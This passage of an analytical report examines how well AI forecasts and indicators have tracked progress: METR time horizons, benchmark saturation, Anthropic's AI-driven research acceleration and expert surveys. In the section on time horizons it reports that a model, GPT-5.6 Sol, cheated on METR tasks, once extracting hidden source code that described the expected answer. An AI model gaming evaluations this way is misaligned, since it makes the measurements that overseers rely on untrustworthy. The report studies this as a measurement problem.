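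If the countdown continued at its recent pace of four percentage points a year, it would reach 100% around January 2027. But if it stayed at 98% until 2040, nothing on the page would show that Thompson had been wrong in 2026, so no scoring rule can be applied to the percentage.

The page contains two tests that someone could score. Thompson wants a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and to assemble IKEA furniture, and he says the furniture test remains open. Either test would be a better forecast than the percentage if it had a deadline, a required success rate and a probability.

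### Forecasters who mark their own work

Like Cotra and the AI Futures Project, the State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions. It is an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the next year. Its editors never change a prediction after publication, and they give a reason for each grade. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

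Partial verdicts leave the most room for judgement. State of AI Report scored its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses, which is a success rate of 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. One hit was a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. The report counted it because the model Kimi K3 came first on one web development ranking, and acknowledged that this was not an overall lead. The wording allowed that verdict, but many readers would have taken the prediction to mean an overall lead.

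A hit rate is also hard to interpret without probabilities. Getting 48% right would be poor for safe predictions and impressive for long shots.

Self-grading does not always favour the forecaster. The AI Futures Project chose an averaging method that gave it a lower mark, and Cotra worsened her Brier score by counting the mathematics paper as done. But forecasters can care about more than their scores, and one who believes that AI is advancing quickly may readily accept a milestone as met even if that worsens her score. The official should therefore consider how a disputed verdict affects both the forecaster's score and the support for her view of AI progress.

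AI graders do not remove the problem. Cotra delegated much of the checking to two models, Fable and Sol, which disagreed about the birthday party. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised one somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated this unlikely. Fable also accepted the four-minute video at first, but when Cotra asked both models for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Fable was also an awkward choice of grader because it was the model that had finished the Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

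Outside graders have interests too. The person who graded Aschenbrenner's predictions runs a website built around the scorecard and relied heavily on an AI model for research and drafting. The grading was useful because he or she published the reasoning and the conditions for changing each verdict, so readers could disagree with a particular step.

### Good forecasts for next year

The most systematic test of AI forecasts with specific dates covers 2025. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

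| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

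The forecasters predicted test scores more accurately than real-world effects. They underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised typical forecasts only to about $19 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, at $17 billion, and overestimated almost every test score.

These results support using indicator sets to forecast the next year's measurements more strongly than they support using them to forecast AGI. Epoch AI split the respondents by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, and the small difference was not statistically significant. People with very different views of the 2030s can agree about next year's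 test scores, so accuracy on one-year questions does not show whose long-range forecast to believe.

In his discussion of AI 2027, Newman wrote that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, messier path make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. One of the AI 2027 forecasters objected that useful evidence would appear earlier, though perhaps without an "obvious smoking gun". Newman then changed his sentence to say that the two views do not differ *much*.

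The AI Futures Project named some of that evidence in its review. For the end of 2026, AI 2027 depicts the leading company earning $55 billion a year and AI software research running 1.9 times as fast because of AI. Its forecasting model also implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. Even if all of this happened, the group expected that it would be hard at the end of 2026 to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

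## Which AI measurements moved first

To predict one AI measurement from another, a forecaster needs to know which tends to move first and how long the other takes to follow. Companies and researchers have published enough figures since GPT-4's release in March 2023 to place the main measurements on one timeline.

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | – | Growing four- to fivefold a year | GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 | – |
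| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | – | – | $410 billion | About $725 billion planned |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 (March) | 142 (December) | 150 (August) | 167 (September) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 minutes (GPT-4, March) | 5 minutes (GPT-4o, May) | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, November) | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | – | $6 billion | Over $20 billion | Over $40 billion (August) |
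| US firms that use AI | – | – | – | From 18% to 22% in eight months |
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs | – | – | – | 19% below their peers (August) |

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many tests on one scale, so models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. The spending figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Sherwood News reported OpenAI's revenue for 2024 and 2025, and The Business Times reported the figure for August 2026. The Census Bureau's figures on firms come from *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The employment gap figure comes from *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen.

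The order looks roughly as expected. Capability scores have climbed since 2023, revenue more than tripled in 2025, and business use is rising by a few percentage points at a time. But the table does not show how far one series lags behind another.

### Why steady growth hides a delay

Suppose capability doubles every four months and revenue follows it exactly a year later. A year contains three doublings, so revenue always reflects a level of capability one-eighth as high as today's. On a graph, this looks identical to revenue that responds at once but earns one-eighth as much for each unit of capability. In general, if capability is *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time, then a delay of *L* gives

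*C*(*t* − *L*) = 2^(−*L*/*D*) × *C*(*t*).

When two series follow smooth exponential curves, a delay between them looks the same as a constant multiplier, so a forecaster can't recover the delay from the curves. Economists can time recessions because their series change direction. Most AI series only rise, so a forecaster has to look for dates when growth became faster or slower.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about 90% faster around April 2024. A corresponding acceleration in revenue would give an estimate of the delay between the two. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, and doubling again by August 2026 would be a similar pace, so these figures show no obvious acceleration.

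Asking whether a firm uses AI does not distinguish a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot from one that has automated a department. The study of young workers' employment compares groups of workers, which is more informative than a single national curve, but other changes affecting the same occupations, such as a slump in technology hiring, could also have widened the gap between groups.

### A better model from less computing power

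OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was the stronger model but probably took less computing power to train. The best ECI score rose by eight points between December 2024 and August 2025, although a forecaster who used the size of the largest training run as a leading indicator would have expected little progress between the two releases.

The two series diverged because training has several stages. A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then improves it in other ways, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. More work on the later stages can produce a better model with less total computation.

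Sarma and colleagues caution that computing power alone is not enough, a warning that applies when computing power grows without progress. GPT-5 was the opposite case, with progress but no larger training run. The lack of a larger run was weak evidence against progress, because developers had another way to achieve it.

Investment did not show the same break. Spending covers data centres for training, experiments and running models, and companies commit the money years before some of the buildings open. Investment is therefore an early signal of how much computing power companies will have, but a weaker signal of how they will use it.

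### The time horizon runs out of tasks

METR estimates a time horizon by giving an AI model tasks that it has also timed people on, or whose length it has estimated. It then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*],

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon does not work alone for two hours, and it does not pass every two-hour task half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

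The horizon estimates for the best models rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 tasks were that long. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

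Near the upper limit, the choice of curve affects the estimated horizon. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had made the curves too shallow, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though its results were strictly better, because occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks.

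The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

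In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates and considered none robust.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
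|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Changing how cheating is counted moves the estimate from 11.3 to 270 hours. That is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. No task in the set exceeded 30 hours, so the 270-hour figure is at least nine times as long as the longest task.

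METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but the measurement could no longer test the trend because METR had used the trend to interpret it.

METR responded with a new set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This figure comes from a press report that relied on another press report, so it is best treated as approximate.

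The new set also includes work that software cannot easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may matter more to the official, who wants to predict the automation of AI research, than another doubling of the time horizon on coding tasks.

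### How the starting year sets the forecast

METR's January release gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon: 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Extrapolating at each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a measured horizon of 320 minutes, gives the following dates.

| Horizon reached | 196 days (since 2019) | 131 days (since 2023) | 89 days (since 2024) |
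|---|---|---|---|
| A work week (40 hours) | June 2027 | December 2026 | August 2026 |
| Three months' work (500 hours) | June 2029 | Spring 2028 | June 2027 |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the date for a three-month horizon by about two years. The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's measurement matters less, because its 95% interval, from 170 to 729 minutes, extends about one doubling either way, which shifts each date by three to eight months.

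Only the work-week row can be checked so far. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, between the dates implied by the two shorter windows and nine months before the date implied by the full series. This supports using recent data, though METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and "about a work week" is imprecise. The March correction would also move every projection a month or two later.

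The choice of window also affects which growth rate a forecast treats as normal. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024, little better than GPT-4's 14 months earlier, so a trend line that begins in 2024 leaves out a period of little growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power and can no longer expand so quickly. A forecaster who uses the 89-day doubling time assumes that this slowdown will not come before her target date. METR's November estimate of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, suggests at most a mild slowdown so far.

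Revisions to old data can also change the trend. Moving to the larger task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from lowering the estimates for older models. Diebold and Rudebusch found a similar problem in the revised index of leading economic indicators.

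In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals around the estimates for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and is clearly better. The series therefore shows growth over several years more reliably than it shows whether progress sped up last spring.

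### Tests that last about 18 months

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported the result in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Both this test and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be hard for AI and easy for people, saturated within about 14 to 18 months of release.

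In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore compares scores on two slightly different tests. The correction cannot explain most of the gain, but it could affect estimates of the month in which progress accelerated.

Short-lived tests also limit the lead times a forecaster can measure. If a score goes from near zero to near 100% in 18 months, and AI reaches the target three years after the test appears, the score will have been flat for the second half of that period. The forecaster will know that AI passed the test some time ago, but she can't use the score to measure how much closer the target has come since.

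The ECI avoids some of this by linking old tests to new ones through models that took both. It rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to other recent estimates. But the agreement adds little evidence, since scores on different tests tend to rise together.

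### AI's part in AI research

The official's best hope for an early signal is a measurement of the work she is trying to predict. Anthropic has published several such measurements. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

The share of code that AI writes is hard to convert into a pace of research. If writing code took a quarter of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would speed up by at most a third. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by less than 20 percentage points from here, however much more work AI takes over.

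Anthropic's automation index is meant to measure responsibility instead. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the increase depends on how the models interpret "led".

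Anthropic has also set a threshold, which is AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company did not believe its models had reached this point and had found no sustained doubling of its pace, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data to examine the claim.

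METR instead estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a figure of 1.9 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both ranges extend well below two, so METR's estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold.

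The estimate also grew as newer models were added to the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces it from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic document to about 1.7 in the next and 1.9 in METR's report, which included unreleased models. He writes that with only public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

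The faster growth began around October 2025, but the automation index was still below 1% four months later. If both figures are right, AI sped up research as an assistant well before Anthropic judged that it was leading much of the work. Staff told METR that they mostly use it as an assistant. The index would then be a lagging indicator of the acceleration, although it could still be a leading indicator of full automation. The share of code was already rising in 2025 and may be a better early sign, but Anthropic's two figures don't date the rise precisely enough to confirm this.

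METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not account for how long it lasted. Readers cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

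The figure may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal growth were 20% faster than in that period, the figure would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Computing power for training is only one of those inputs, so METR could be right about it and still have underestimated the others.

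Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, all the work together would take about half as long.

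### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam mainly argues that test results greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. From OpenAI's and Google's internal data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend imply.

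Some of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR times skilled contractors who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. The tasks also differ, because METR checks that its tasks are clear and solvable, while OpenAI's researchers may give an agent a vague or impossible request. Naam tried to adjust for such requests.

However, OpenAI reported that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates shows how both descriptions can be right. The fit assumes that the two groups of tasks last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

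| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The implied horizons are rough because they rest on only two success rates for each month. The 80% figures are especially rough because they describe tasks much shorter than those in the data.

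Naam's warning against reading METR's horizon as the length of real research task that AI can handle is therefore well supported. His claim that progress is much slower in practice depends on the success rate. A company that can run an agent several times and check the results may gain a lot from 50% success, but one that needs to trust the first answer gains less. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can still contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

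### Robust signals and accurate ones

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people use to judge AI timelines. The last column compares each rating with the record since 2023.

| Signal | Robustness | Difficulty for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with a probably smaller training run |
| Capital investment | High | It has only risen, so there is no turn to time |
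| Forecasters moving AGI dates closer | High | They read many of the same test scores and announcements |
| Continued scaling laws | Medium | Gains can come from new training methods instead |
| Specific AGI dates | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Economists disagree about how fast AI will spread |

The ratings measure consistency and independence rather than accuracy. If a signal such as computing power rates highly, a forecaster can trust only the direction of its trend and may still predict the wrong year from it.

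The third signal's independence is also debatable. Sarma and colleagues give it a high rating because surveys, prediction markets and models all moved towards earlier dates. But elsewhere they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar.

Test scores are missing from this list because Sarma and colleagues discuss capabilities separately. They recommend tracking time horizons and privately held tests as leading indicators in case AGI comes soon. A score measures what a model can do when someone tests it, so it is at best a coincident indicator of capability. Public scores often come even later. Anthropic finished training a model in July that was still unreleased when METR reported in November, so the public record was more than three months behind the company's own.

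Test scores can rise before adoption does, but a forecaster who wants to predict adoption needs tests of the abilities firms are still waiting for. A rise in a coding score from 90% to 95% does little to predict adoption if customers are waiting for agents that make fewer mistakes on messy work. Most well-known tests leave out such work because it is hard to grade.

### Which delays can be estimated

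Nobody can yet estimate how long gains in AI capability take to show up in revenue, business use or employment, because the data series are too short and lack turning points that can be matched across them. The lead time before automated research is also unknown, because automated research has not yet been achieved. A forecaster can still assume a delay, but should present it as a judgement.

The delay between METR's tests and OpenAI's real tasks is easier to estimate, because both measure tasks in hours of human work. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon was 51 minutes in March 2026, a level Claude 3.7 Sonnet had roughly reached on METR's tests 13 months earlier. By October, OpenAI's figure was 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's series had passed that level 14 to 18 months earlier, between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The delay may be growing, as Naam argues, but two rough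 comparisons are not enough to show it.

If METR's tests reached a work week in September 2026 and the delay is 13 to 18 months, OpenAI's agents would complete half of their week-long research tasks without help between October 2027 and March 2028. If the delay is growing, the date would be later. The official could check this forecast before her deadline if OpenAI starts publishing success rates for tasks longer than eight hours.

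## Comparison with expert surveys and forecasting panels

The official could look up what experts already expect instead of building an indicator set. Other people have already paid for surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters that cover many of the same milestones. Building her own set is worthwhile only if it provides information that these surveys and panels don't.

### Three ways of asking

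In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those contacted. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and the probability of reaching the milestone by then. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The survey's "median" date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

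The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI and other threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. Some questions had early deadlines, so researchers can already score them.

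The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025. Every month it collects predictions from AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a plan to continue for three years. LEAP can track how the same people revise their forecasts, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey.

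### From 2060 to 2042

AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Neither milestone requires anyone to adopt the technology.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
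|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round.

The expected date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Expectations about smaller tasks changed much less over the same 14 months. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were expected earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Respondents seem to have changed their minds more about the gap between these tasks and HLMI than about the tasks themselves.

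The gap between the two columns is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it, but it may be the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider four particular occupations and then name one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think harder about obstacles.

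Forecasts of HLMI depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for several fixed years, and their 50% date was 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. But AI Impacts has used both wordings each time, so the change from survey to survey is more trustworthy than any one date.

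LEAP also had a wording problem. One question asked what percentage of panellists would pick "rapid progress" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected. The two can differ, since a panellist who is certain that 25% of the panel will pick that description gives it no chance of being the majority view.

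AI Impacts collected the answers to its 2024 survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the forecasts predate the growth of METR's 50% time horizon from under an hour to about a work week. Portfolio reports that 10% of those invited responded and that the team analysed 1,580 answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

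### The surveys' own milestones

The survey's 39 specific tasks should be easier to check than HLMI. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system within a year that does it. In 2023, respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could fine-tune a language model (adapt it with further training) on its own. Coding agents can probably do both by now. That fits the forecast, but nobody recorded when each task became feasible, so we can't tell whether the forecast was too slow.

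The forecasts about mathematics look much worse. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but Ajeya Cotra still found their writing poor when she reviewed her own ten forecasts. A leading lab might produce a bestselling novel if it spent a year trying, and people dispute whether AI can yet write a whole mathematics paper, but the respondents still appear to have got the order wrong.

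Expert forecasts have not all been too late. AI Impacts first asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, and respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. The dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. The later respondents evidently thought their predecessors had been too optimistic about many milestones, though not about the official's target.

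The method also gives forecast dates that are too late for the easiest tasks. The fitted curves start at the time of the survey, so even a task that AI can already do gets a date in the future.

### What the tournament got wrong

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 older predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, is a reason not to trust a prediction just because an expert made it. But the analysis concerns individual predictions, and experts' predictions can resemble other people's and still differ in accuracy.

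By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, so its forecasts could be tested directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
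| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they were not independent. If they amount to a single surprise about the pace of progress, the ratio is closer to three.

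Optimism may also explain part of the experts' advantage. On green technology, experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate and AI experts were different people, but in both fields they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which helped their accuracy when progress was fast.

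Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individually, neither beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so this result does not show that trends would have predicted the four AI scores. It does support using a trend as the baseline for the official's indicator set.

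The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### The 80% time horizon

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked panellists to forecast an indicator, the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

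About 8.4 months of the year remained. If the horizon doubled every 4.2 months, in line with recent estimates, it would reach

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4.2) = 6 hours.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours. The table compares the panel's answers with trends that a forecaster could have used. Three of the trends come from METR's January release and describe the 50% horizon, so they are only a rough guide to the 80% horizon.

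| Forecast or trend | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | 6.4 months |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 4.3 months |
| Doubling every 4.2 months | 6 hours | 4.2 months |
| Trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours | 2.9 months |

The experts' answer is close to what the whole series since 2019 implies. They may have known the trend but doubted that its faster recent pace would last.

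On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'. The result supports the faster trends, but less strongly than it might seem, because the record jumps when a strong model appears and can then stay the same for months.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but indirectly. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week is for 50% success, on a new set of tasks. In March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at just under 12 hours, about eight times the 80% figure from which the panel started. If the same ratio applied to GPT-6 Astra, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to five hours at 80%. Ramez Naam's estimate from test scores is nearly nine hours, 33 times the 16 minutes he found at OpenAI.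 Both estimates are crude, but both are well above 3.4 hours.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. At 4.2 months per doubling, it would happen around February 2027. At the slower pace implied by the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for December 2026, it would happen in autumn 2027. For the horizon to grow from 3.4 hours then to eight hours in 2030, growth would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. Medians from separate questions need not be exactly consistent, but a gap this large suggests that many experts either expected a sharp slowdown or did not work out what their December forecast implied for the eight-hour date.

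Trend models can make larger errors in the opposite direction. The forecasting model behind AI 2027 implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

### Slow readers or a harder target

One explanation for late dates in surveys is that experts respond slowly to indicators. The tournament and the time-horizon question both support this, because everyone was predicting the same measurement, so differences in definitions cannot explain the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted the 2025 score on FrontierMath almost exactly and overestimated the 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified.

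Small revisions are weaker evidence of slow updating than they may seem, because a forecaster who expected events to go roughly as they did has little reason to revise. LEAP's eighth survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their importance to society. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their answers by no more than one point.

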